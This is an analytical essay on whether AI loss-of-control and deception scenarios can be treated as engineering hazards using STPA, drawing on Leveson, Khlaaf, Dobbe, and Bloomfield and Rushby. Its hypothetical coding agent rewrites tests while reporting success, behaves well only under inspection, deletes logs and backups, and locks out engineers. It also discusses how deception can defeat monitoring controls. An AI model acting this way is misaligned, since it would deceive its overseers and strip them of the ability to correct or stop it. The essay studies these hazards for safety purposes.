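# Whether AI catastrophe scenarios can be analysed as engineering hazards

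## What a hazard analysis needs, and which AI scenarios are in dispute

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes hazard analysis in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) as "investigating an accident before it occurs". Safety engineers take a system, such as a chemical plant or an aircraft, work out which of its possible states could end in harm, and look for ways to keep it out of those states.

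Researchers have begun to apply hazard analysis to artificial intelligence, but disagree about how far it can go. They disagree about scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, or AI systems mislead the people who oversee them. The most extreme outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or disempowerment from which humanity cannot recover. Some critics say that these scenarios have no definite system, identifiable dangerous state or failure rate for an engineer to analyse, and that they draw attention away from harms that can be demonstrated now. Others reply that safety-critical fields routinely analyse disasters that have never happened.

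### The vocabulary, applied to a tank

In a handbook for working engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. For a steel tank that holds gas under pressure in a factory, a loss would be a dead worker or a wrecked building. A failed mission or a leak of secret information can also count.

A hazard is a system state that, combined with worst-case conditions around the system, will lead to a loss. For the tank, that state is a pressure higher than the wall can hold. If the pressure climbs that high at night in an empty building, nobody gets hurt, but the tank is still in a hazardous state. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material when the weather keeps it away from people. Engineers can control the release but not the weather, so they draw the system boundary (the line between what they can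 design or control and its environment) with the release inside and the weather outside.

Even experienced analysts confuse failure with hazard. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function. A relief valve that sticks shut has failed, and this may cause the hazard, which is the overpressure. An accident, which *Engineering a Safer World* defines as an unplanned event that brings an unacceptable loss, can also happen without any component failing. In one of the book's examples, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, even though the brakes worked as designed.

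Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a hazard in which a language model writes biased text that disproportionately harms some groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

With these words in hand, the work usually goes in roughly this order:

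1. Fix the system. For the tank, that might mean the vessel, its valves and gauges, and the operators who fill it.
2. Name the losses, starting with deaths and injuries.
3. Find the hazardous states, such as pressure above what the wall can hold.
4. Trace the causes. Moisture may have corroded the steel, or an operator may have misread a gauge.
5. Judge how bad the loss would be and how likely it is.
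6. Impose controls, then check that they have not introduced new hazards.

Engineers' first choice of control is a design that cannot produce the hazard, such as a process that needs no pressure. If that isn't possible, they try to make the hazard rare and easy to handle, for example with a relief valve. Mesh screens to catch the fragments are the last choice because they do nothing until the tank has burst.

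### Counting failures, or looking for lost control

Safety engineers disagree about steps 4 and 5. The older tradition treats an accident as a chain of failures. In the tank's case, moisture gets in, the steel corrodes, the weakened wall ruptures at working pressure, and fragments hit someone. Analysts estimate the probability of each link and multiply them. Suppose, with invented figures, that moisture gets into one tank in ten each year, one wet tank in twenty corrodes badly and unnoticed, one badly corroded tank in ten ruptures, and one rupture in five injures somebody. The product is one injury per 10,000 tanks each year. If better inspection cuts unnoticed corrosion to one wet tank in forty, the injury rate halves, and the factory can compare that gain with the cost of the inspectors.

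This is very useful, but it requires observations of many tanks. It also requires the parts to behave the same way in combination as they do separately. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also shut down the unit powering the valves that should have cleared the smoke, so the battery and its safeguard failed together.

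This approach has a deeper problem with software. Engineers can record the rates at which steel corrodes and valves stick, but software failures, as Khlaaf stresses, are systematic. They come from design flaws and recur whenever the same conditions do. An analyst who treats them as random breakage learns little about the flaw. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a model's designers determine how it learns but not what it learns.

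Leveson's alternative treats safety as a control problem. Every system has controllers, which may be people or software, that send commands to a process and receive feedback about its state. Each controller acts on a model of that state, and the model may be wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, lists what a controller must have: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. On this view, an analyst asks how the system could lose any of these, whether or not a part has broken. Leveson and Thomas teach a procedure for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

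*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, that shows why the change of view is useful. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, because liquid must not enter the flare. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor blew up. Up to the final rupture, every protective device had worked as its designers intended. Both operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

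An analyst could not have foreseen this from a table of valve failure rates. An analyst looking at control would ask when closing the line to the flare could be dangerous, and could work out from an understanding of the plant, without statistics, that the danger arises when gas is building up behind it. This is easy to say in hindsight, and an analyst who shared the general belief about the catalyst might have considered the gas build-up and dismissed it.

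Leveson is arguing for her own method, STPA, and she acknowledges that scientific comparisons are scarce. The one she rates most highly looked at a fertilizer plant. One team used HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers go through a plant's diagrams asking about deviations such as too much flow or none. They recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, applied STPA to the same design information and found the flaw with less than half the people and in less than half the time. This suggests that analysts can find a cause of a real accident from a design before anyone has operated it, though one plant is thin evidence that STPA is better than other methods in general.

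For AI, the main difference between the traditions is the data they need. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so an analyst who must multiply failure rates can draw the chain of events but has no figures to multiply. An analyst of control needs a description of who controls what, with which commands and what feedback, but this analysis does not produce a probability. Leveson accepts that limitation and redefines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints. This definition may help an engineer decide where to add a valve, but it is less useful to someone choosing between spending on the valve and spending on something else.

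### The disputed scenarios

Arguments about AI catastrophe often switch between a particular program and AI in general, so a specific example helps. Suppose a company that builds AI models uses one as a coding agent, a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. When an engineer assigns it a task, the agent reads files, edits the company's code, runs tests and changes settings on the company's machines. Those machines may include the ones that record and restrict what the agent does.

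In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined a similar case, in which an agent of unknown trustworthiness is deployed inside an AI company to run research experiments. The threat in that analysis is that the agent smuggles out the company's code. The concern here is wider because the agent can also alter the systems around it.

The example specifies who owns the agent, what it does and where it operates. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models usually lack an operational design domain, the engineering term for the stated conditions of use under which a system should work properly. Without one, she says, there are too many possible applications to assess. An agent used by one company is closer to having a design domain than a public chatbot is, although permission to "edit any code we own" is still quite broad.

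Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen within a few minutes if an AI agent revoked its engineers' access, started copies of itself on other machines and kept working after someone ordered it to stop. In the catastrophic version, the same thing happens across systems that whole societies depend on. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out commands that come at the wrong time or last for the wrong duration as especially hard to deal with, because AI systems can act so much faster than their human controllers. A correct shutdown order could fail because an engineer gave it ten minutes late.

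Loss of control could also happen gradually, without any single event that would raise an alarm. A company might let an AI agent make small code changes without review, and then larger ones. Reviewers start to skim, and the people who understood the old code leave. After a few years, switching the agent off would halt the business, and nobody on the staff could explain what half of the code does. Gradual disempowerment is the same process across an economy or a government.

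Industrial safety can also decline slowly. Before the gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, which killed at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates, the management of the pesticide-chemical plant had turned off a refrigeration unit to save money. The plant's manual called for storage at no more than 5°C, but the chemical was usually at nearly 20°C. Management raised the alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C, and workers stopped logging the temperature. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a safety margin that eroded through a series of decisions, none of which was intended to make the plant dangerous. A constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is relevant to the same kind of drift: safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model "at all times". Meeting this requirement "at all times" is demanding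 because a company can meet it on the day of release and fall behind a year later.

In a deception scenario, an AI system causes its overseers to hold false beliefs about its behaviour or aims. The coding agent might report that its work passed every test without saying that it had rewritten the tests, or it might follow the rules only in situations that resemble an inspection. Engineers are familiar with false feedback; at Moerdijk the reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal its hot spots. Deception differs from a faulty gauge because the false information comes from the system that the overseers are trying to control, and it may vary with how they check. Deception can also lead to either kind of loss of control, because overseers do not correct a system they believe is working well.

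A hazard analysis does not require a scenario that ends in extinction. A company locked out of its own servers for an afternoon has suffered a loss in the ordinary engineering sense. Getting from that loss to extinction takes many more steps, and someone could find the first few believable but the rest too vague to analyse.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether an engineer can analyse such scenarios as hazards may be asking any of the following:

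- Can an analyst describe them as hazards, with a system, a loss and a dangerous state that leads from one to the other?
- Can anyone measure their risk?
- Should they take priority over harms that are already happening?

A hazard analysis can explain how an accident happens without measuring how often it happens. The account of Moerdijk identifies a dangerous state and explains how the plant reached it, but contains no figure for how often such plants explode. Someone trained to count failures may therefore take "we have no failure data" as an admission that no analysis has been done, while someone trained in Leveson's tradition takes it to mean only that one kind of analysis is unavailable.

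Likelihoods are hard to measure for present harms as well as for catastrophes. Khlaaf assigns a likelihood band to her example of biased text, but she leaves the method for determining such likelihoods outside the scope of her paper and calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem. If a lack of measured likelihoods ruled out hazard analysis, it would also rule out much of the work on present harms.

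Priority depends on the other two answers, but also on what the alternatives cost, whom each harm affects, and how much weight a severe outcome deserves when its likelihood is unknown. Two engineers could agree that the coding agent locking out its operators is a hazard and that nobody knows how likely it is, and still want to spend next year's safety budget on different things.

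## The objection, premise by premise

The critics' case comes in pieces, from texts about language models, military procurement and an international report on AI risks. Put together, and stated as strongly as the pieces allow, it goes like this:

1. A hazard belongs to a specified system in a specified use.
2. An analyst must be able to trace it to a loss.
3. Someone must be able to assess its likelihood from evidence.
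4. Scenarios in which AI systems escape control or deceive their overseers meet none of these conditions.
5. So engineers cannot analyse them as hazards, and treating work on them as safety work does harm.

None of the critics below asserts all five steps, and some of them would reject at least one.

### Where the pieces come from

Khlaaf argues most directly for specifying a use, without which she calls the evaluation of general models "intractable". She compares the problem with aviation, where a regulator approves a particular vehicle design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. She proposes describing each intended use in detail, including the application, the people involved, the data and the interfaces, and searching the combinations for hazards. In one of her examples, a calculation error corrupts a self-driving car's speed limit and the car accelerates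 out of control. She also makes loss part of the definition of a hazard, writing that hazards are "by definition, linked to specific types of harms or losses that stakeholders identify". But her paper does not discuss loss of control over AI or human extinction, so applying her conditions to those scenarios extends her argument beyond what she wrote there.

Her main quarrel is with AI researchers who equate safety with alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. An engineer would call that a system requirement, like requiring a self-driving car to get into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could reach the correct lane every time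 and still cause crashes. This is a good reason to reject "the model is aligned" as proof of safety, but it doesn't count against the disputed scenarios, because a coding agent that locks out its engineers is dangerous whether it has misunderstood its task or is carrying it out efficiently.

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025), both at the AI Now Institute, go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. AI companies present tests of their models' capabilities and potential misuse as safety work. Khlaaf and West reply that such concerns are "not context- or safety-specific hazards or failure modes as traditionally defined", though they allow that safety thinking can improve capability tests. In a parenthesis, they dismiss worries about speculative capabilities, arguing that nobody can verify them and that safety frameworks therefore do not apply. This is the closest any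 of these critics comes to saying that the AI scenarios fail the conditions outright.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to some statements in the frameworks of companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and in related research. One example is the claim that a model will not autonomously try to undermine its developer's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. They point out that nobody has defined "undermine", "autonomously" or "catastrophe" here or quantified the claim, and that nobody has evidence for it "beyond hypothetical scenarios". This objection weakens the reassurance rather than the catastrophe scenarios, because a company that cannot show its model won't undermine its safeguards has not ruled out the danger. They regard existential risks as speculative, but they need other grounds for that view.

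An analyst can supply missing definitions. For the coding agent, "undermine" could mean changing, without an engineer's approval, the permissions or logs on the machines that restrict it. Missing evidence is harder to supply, but it can turn up later, so a complaint made in April 2025 about missing evidence needs checking against what has happened since.

The same critics readily discuss loss of control when the setting is specific. They warn that weaknesses in the supply chain of military AI could push weapons systems towards unlawful targeting and "a loss of human control". They therefore seem to object more to scenarios without a specific setting than to the idea of losing control.

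In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues from Leveson's tradition. He was replying to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The experts had put loss of control among "malfunctions", alongside bias and unreliability. Dobbe objects that they did not explain how they chose their risks or how complete the list was. He also thinks they concentrated on technical remedies, when safety depends on a whole system of software, operators, users and organisations. In the heading of his conclusion, he calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. That is a severe verdict on the technology, and it gives no reason to worry less about losing control of it.

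Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in showing that critical software such as an aircraft's flight controls is safe enough to use, make a similar complaint in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). To them, the commitments from that year's AI summit in Seoul seem to assume worst-case uses without explaining why those uses were chosen over others. The complaint is fair, because a list not derived from losses may leave out something important. The remedy is to derive the list from losses, and loss of control might well still be on it.

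The critics also disagree with one another. Khlaaf rejects a definition of safety as the prevention of failures due to accidents, which she finds in, among other places, a 2020 workshop paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe. A bigger disagreement is about quantifying risk. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) lists among Leveson's lessons that probabilistic methods do not provide safety guarantees, while Khlaaf and Myers West fault AI companies for failing to quantify the risk they would tolerate. Anyone who cites both in support of the full argument has to decide what the demand for a likelihood means.

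### What else the conditions would rule out

Engineers broadly accept that safety is a property of a system in use. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Applied strictly, though, this condition rules out much more than catastrophe scenarios. For example, the finding that a general model writes biased text also concerns a model with no stated use. A critic who rejects loss of control for this reason must either reject the bias finding too or specify a use for the model.

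Bloomfield and Rushby recommend taking representative applications through the ordinary safety process, because no one can otherwise tell whether the proposed checks are adequate. This also works for some of the disputed scenarios, such as the coding agent that locks out its engineers.

If nobody can assess a general-purpose model, that is a reason to narrow its use, which is roughly what Khlaaf wants. A regulator would likewise keep an aeroplane on the ground if it could not evaluate it. But being unable to assess a model does not show that a particular accident cannot happen.

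The requirement that a loss be traceable rules out very little, at least near the start of the scenarios. In the severity scale that Khlaaf adopts, the top category, "catastrophic", includes death but also "significant system or asset loss", so a lockout at one company might already qualify. But because that category begins with a single death, the scale can't distinguish one death from extinction. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to define "catastrophic" and "existential" carefully. This has to come first, because nobody can trace a path to a loss without knowing what the loss is.

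Much of the argument's force comes from the demand for a likelihood assessed "from evidence", which is an ambiguous phrase. If it means a record of past failures, as it could, the condition would exclude hazards that engineers routinely work on. For the most critical aircraft systems, for example, the target is a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can establish such a figure from flight records alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say that builders reach these levels only through the most disciplined engineering and a massive investment in assurance.

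Even a good record of meeting requirements can mislead, because the requirements may miss a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and that the accidents came from requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. The software met its requirements, but the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

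If "evidence" can be of any kind, the condition is much more reasonable, and engineers can sometimes meet it without counting anything. For example, they can argue that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core is designed to contain too little of the fissile material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than one in which the core contains enough material but a calculation shows that an explosion is very unlikely.

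Neither side of the AI dispute can easily use this argument, because it depends on physicists' understanding of chain reactions. Developers have no comparable understanding of what a trained model will do, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the usual tests, such as random inputs and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, deliver "very low confidence". So for a capable agent with broad access to a company's machines, nobody can rule out loss of control the way reactor engineers rule out a bomb-like explosion, or derive its likelihood from the design.

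Khlaaf and Myers West ask for numbers that belong later in the process. They reproduce a standard scale on which the strictest level allows a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. By Khlaaf's own description, engineers set a target like this after they have found a hazard and decided that it needs controlling. A company should have to meet such a target before it puts a model into a weapon, but an engineer doesn't need one to add loss of control to the list of things to examine.

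### Whether calling it safety work does harm

The final step contains a separate causal claim, that studying the scenarios makes people less safe. This wouldn't follow even if engineers could not analyse them.

Khlaaf and Myers West describe several ways it might. An official may approve a military system because its maker has a document called a "safety case", even though the document lacks the structured argument and evidence that engineers expect, showing that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Companies can also use talk of existential risk and an arms race with China to justify adopting AI quickly under weaker standards. People also lose respect for the word "safety". US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech where he also called for reliable power plants, which safety engineering helps to provide.

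As evidence that standards have dropped, Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. They say the task force tested capabilities instead of building on established safety practice, and was then replaced by a unit designed for rapid experimentation. They also criticise the Israeli military for using models with poor Arabic to help choose targets in Gaza.

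If their account is accurate, these are serious failures that put lives at risk. It is much less clear that concern about AI catastrophe caused them. Armed forces have plenty of other reasons to adopt new technology quickly, and Khlaaf and Myers West offer no comparison that would separate those reasons from the influence of people worried about extinction. The warning about false safety cases is more convincing, because a familiar term can mislead an official whatever the company's motives were. But a company could avoid this harm by doing a proper hazard analysis of loss of control, so the warning supports the whole argument only if such an analysis is impossible. Whether concern about catastrophe also draws attention from present harms is another empirical question.

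### Engineers who would analyse the scenarios anyway

In their 2024 conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby share many of the critics' complaints but draw a different conclusion. They accept that existential threats and general-purpose models are difficult cases for the traditional process. The analyst does not know where the model will operate, what will surround it, or in any detail how it works. They still try to apply the process, and say that the need for rigorous hazard analysis will grow as AI systems become capable of posing intolerable risks. They also want analysts to consider recovery, both before and after a situation escalates, which can be useful even when nobody knows how likely escalation is.

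Bloomfield and Rushby are more explicit in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025). They write that an AI with contrary goals "is a hazard that should be recognized", but they also consider the hazards of true artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) "impossible to identify", and existential risks "inadequately defined". These statements seem slightly at odds. One way to reconcile them is that an engineer can know that a system working against its operators is dangerous without being able to list everything it might do. An incomplete list is a weak basis for declaring a system safe, though it may be good enough for deciding where to put some controls.

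In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) also disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about misuse. They say that hazards may come from what a system can do, even when it has not failed. One of their examples is a model that tells a malicious user how to make a biological weapon.

Mylius goes further in practice than either of them by applying STPA to a specific case, an AI agent inside an AI company. Bloomfield and Rushby's evidence is more interesting, because they have little sympathy with the people who worry most about extinction. In their 2025 paper, they call existential threats "remote" and the focus on them "a distraction amounting to regulatory capture". Their main reason is a forecast, made in October 2025, that the technology was a long way from real intelligence. That forecast can justify postponing the work, but it doesn't affect whether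 an engineer could do it.

In the same paper they say that existential threats require "massive assurance" even at low probability, because they are so significant, and that regulators are paying too much attention to trivial tests and to protections built into the models. They expect the real defences, such as "coordinated destructive resistance", to lie outside the system. For now, though, they would put policy attention and resources into the harm that people could do with systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025.

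## Whether loss of control and deception fit the definition of a hazard

Whether a scenario counts as a hazard depends partly on which definition the engineer uses. Leveson and Thomas's definition is stricter than those in three widely used standards.

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, defines a hazard as an actual or possible condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" resulting in death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment, according to *System Safety*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which provides a shared vocabulary for the committees that write international safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, uses the Guide's definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*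 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on how AI developers argue that their models are safe, also uses it, and follows the Guide in defining a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm.

| Definition | What a hazard is | Is the coding agent a hazard just because it is capable and has broad permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson and Thomas | A system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment | No |
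| MIL-STD-882E | A condition that could lead to an unplanned harmful event | Arguably |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, IEC 61508 | A potential source of harm | Yes |

Under Guide 51, a hazard is a potential source of harm. That definition covers a bread knife as well as an agent that can rewrite a company's code, so a critic who uses it will find it hard to deny that the disputed scenarios involve hazards. Accepting this doesn't concede much, since nearly every useful machine meets the definition.

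The word "unplanned" in the military definition is best read as "not planned by the people responsible for the system". If the system's own plans counted, an agent's deliberate lockout of its engineers could be called planned, and a machine's harmful behaviour would stop counting as a mishap once the machine became able to plan.

### Rewriting the usual phrases

Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a well-formed hazard:

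- It is a state or condition of the whole system, so neither the weather nor a leaking hydraulic line qualifies.
- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- It is a state that people want to prevent. An aircraft in flight could crash, but nobody would build aircraft if flight were a state to avoid.

They also warn against using words such as "unsafe" or "unintended" to describe a hazard, because the analyst's job is to specify what those words mean. Most common descriptions of AI catastrophe fail these tests, but an analyst can often rewrite them to pass.

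"AI takes over" describes an outcome that people find unacceptable, so it is a loss, but it is badly worded because a loss shouldn't name a component or a cause. For the coding agent, a better wording is "the company can no longer decide what runs on its own machines". This doesn't assume a cause, since a ransomware gang could inflict the same loss. The equivalent for a whole society is that people lose the power to decide how their institutions run, which a military coup could also bring about.

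"The model is deceptive" and "the model is misaligned" each describe one component. Leveson and Thomas list several causes that analysts mistake for hazards, including "brake failure not annunciated", meaning that the brakes fail and the crew gets no warning. A model that breaks a rule and reports that it followed it is rather similar. Leveson and Thomas leave such causes to a later step, because naming one cause in a hazard makes it easy to overlook the others. If the company's safety team writes down "deceptive model" as its hazard, it may work hard on detecting lies and miss a stolen password or an honest agent with too many permissions.

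"We lose control of the AI" is closer. An uncontrolled aircraft is one of the handbook's own examples of a suitably specific condition. But people in aviation know what a pilot must be able to make an aircraft do, and there is no such common understanding for a coding agent. The analyst has to say which commands must work, and how quickly. One version is "the agent can make changes its operators cannot halt or reverse in time". Set out in the handbook's format, with each hazard linked to its losses, the start of an analysis might look like this:

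- **L-1:** People die or suffer injury.
- **L-2:** The company can no longer decide what runs on its own machines.
- **H-1:** The agent can make changes to permissions, logs or backups that its operators cannot halt or reverse in time [L-1, L-2].
- **SC-1:** Operators must be able to halt or reverse any such change within a stated time [H-1].
- **SC-2:** If the agent makes a change that they cannot halt or reverse, they must detect it and limit the damage [H-1].

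The last two are safety constraints. An analyst gets SC-1 by requiring the opposite of the hazard, while SC-2 covers what to do if it occurs anyway.

H-1 is a state of the system because it describes the agent, the machines and the operators together. It leads to a loss if, for example, the agent deletes the backups just before a disk fails. The company also has good reason to prevent it, because H-1 lists particular kinds of change. Without the list, it would cover sending an email, which nobody can reverse but which the company may well want the agent to do.

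The inability to stop an agent is a state, although someone might object that H-1 describes only what the agent could do. One of the example hazards in Leveson and Thomas is a state of the same kind, a satellite that is "unable to collect scientific data". An engineer can check for the state in H-1 by having the agent make a harmless change and timing how long it takes to undo.

The phrase "in time" needs a number. The handbook's examples use placeholders such as "TBD seconds" until the designers know enough to fill them in. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent can delete every backup in four minutes and that someone checks the alerts every fifteen minutes. The hazard is then present whenever the agent is running, whatever its aims. The company can remove that instance of the hazard by delaying every deletion by an hour, provided the agent can't change the delay rule.

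This reasoning doesn't assume that models scheme. The safety team can list H-1 without evidence of scheming, so critics who ask for proof of deceptive models before any hazard analysis are asking too early. Such evidence helps the team estimate how likely a loss is and judge which controls would hold up.

The rewriting is less satisfying for the catastrophic version. An analyst can write "AI agents can make changes to power, food and payment systems that nobody can halt or reverse in time", which has the right form. But this covers so many systems and operators that no engineer could test it by making a harmless change and timing how long it takes to halt or reverse. It could serve as a heading for more specific hazards, which would need separate analysis.

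Gradual loss of control raises a different problem, because companies may accept dependence on an agent as a condition of doing business. "The company cannot operate without the agent" is a state of the system, and the company could test for it by switching the agent off for a day. But most companies can't operate without electricity either, and they accept this much as airlines accept flight. A better candidate for a hazard is "the company depends on code that nobody on its staff can correct", because the company gains nothing from its staff being unable to correct the code.

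The third test requires a hazard to involve factors that designers or operators can manage. A critic could also say that an AI far more capable than its operators fails this test, because nobody could prevent it from doing anything. The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which adapts the method for software teams, advises them to document hazards outside their control anyway, because someone else may need to manage the risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* answers that designers should not build the system if the analysis shows that no effective control structure is possible. They can then prevent the hazardous state by not building the system, even if nobody could end that state later.

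### Where deception belongs

In STPA, analysts list the hazards, identify unsafe control actions, and then work out how each could happen. In one example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brake controller doesn't brake after touchdown because the anti-skid system makes the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero, and the controller registers the aircraft as already stopped. Every part may be working, but the controller's model of the aircraft is wrong because it interprets the feedback incorrectly.

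For the coding agent, the controller is an engineer who can revoke its access. An unsafe control action would be "the engineer does not revoke access while the agent is deleting logs". Leveson and Thomas require this statement to describe what is actually happening. The engineer's false belief belongs in the next step, the loss scenario. She thinks the agent is running tests because its progress summaries describe tests and she has no other way to see what it is doing. Deception is one possible explanation for the false summaries, so it is a causal factor. The hazard is still that she cannot stop or undo the deletions in time.

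*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* classifies deception in much the same way. Its table of causal factors lists an AI that feeds inaccurate information to the sensors as a reason for the controller's flawed picture of the process. The hazard column contains only a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", for the analyst of a particular system to fill in.

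The analyst must also explain why the feedback was false, because otherwise nobody can prevent it. An aircraft may fail to register its landing because its wheels are skimming over a wet runway or because a sensor is faulty. In the agent's case, training may have rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. The agent may instead have left out part of its work by mistake, or it may be hiding its work to pursue some other aim. An outsider may also have altered the summaries.

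A record of the agent's actions that neither the agent nor outsiders can edit is a control that works against all of these, so the company can install it without first settling which explanation is right. But it would not help much against an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. The record would be accurate, but the engineers would still draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent will do next. Leveson and Thomas also have a category for this, in which a controller receives correct feedback and misinterprets it.

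Extending the method to security means asking how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept the feedback. In the examples given, the adversary interferes with an aircraft's signals. A deceptive agent may have access to any extra sensor engineers add. Deception can therefore defeat several safeguards at once, which makes it a particularly serious cause. Classifying it as a cause doesn't make it less serious. A false belief was also among the causes of the explosion at Moerdijk.

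Feakins and colleagues instead classify deception as a hazardous event. They sketch an argument that an AI system will not lead to catastrophic impact, with one part for each of two hazardous events. The first is the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during testing while concealing different aims. Each part includes evidence about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

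Guide 51's definitions are loose enough to count having hidden aims as an event, but this is a little odd, because hidden aims are a lasting property of a model rather than something that happens at a particular time. The developer releasing a model after its tests miss the hidden aims would be an event. The label makes little practical difference as long as the developer also examines ways of losing control that involve no deception.

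### A risk equation and two pathways

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made an early attempt to bring this vocabulary to AI catastrophe. They complained that the existing literature relied on "inchoate hazard analysis" and offered a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using a less dangerous chemical, reduce exposure by building the plant far from towns, or reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

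Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the result by people's ability to cope. They write that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI, and conclude that the risk of an existential catastrophe is "limitlessly great". The equation is useful for showing several places to intervene, but it can't support that conclusion. Dividing by zero gives the same answer for every scenario without recovery, however unlikely, so the result can't help people decide which scenario to work on first.

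Their "nines of reliability" are more helpful. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, the expected time until the next one is also ten times longer. A developer could use nines to compare two safeguards against the same permanent loss, but only if someone can estimate *p*.

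Hendrycks and Mazeika also list eight speculative "hazards and failure modes", including deception. By the stricter tests, some of these are not hazards. Proxy misspecification (giving a system a faulty objective) is a cause, and enfeeblement, in which humanity hands over so much to machines that it can no longer govern itself, is closer to a loss.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps routes from hazard to harm for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AIs with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy.

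Both hazards fit Guide 51's definition, which is close to Chin's, but general capability fails the aircraft-in-flight test because it is what customers are paying for. Chin acknowledges that the hazard in the gradual pathway is "largely desirable" and that most of the controls must therefore come later, as AI spreads through the economy. The choice of hazard matters because people who name capability will think first of limiting it, while those who name changes that operators can't undo will think of permissions, delays and backups.

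Chin's historical comparison for gradual loss of control is easier to restate as a hazard. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion, after a large order set off rapid selling by trading algorithms. One could describe the hazard as a market in which automated orders can drive prices down faster than people can intervene. That is the same kind of state as H-1, and it had built up over several years as trading algorithms spread through the market. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 military coup in Chile. The hazard there could be a government that has no way to stop its own armed forces, which also resembles H-1. But people carried out the whole coup, and Chin takes the steps of the AI pathway from a work of fiction.

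### Whether losing control is already a loss

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes Francesca Gomez's view that losing control is a harm in its own right, alongside financial loss and loss of life. She regards it as a psychological harm that people should prevent even if it leads to no other harm.

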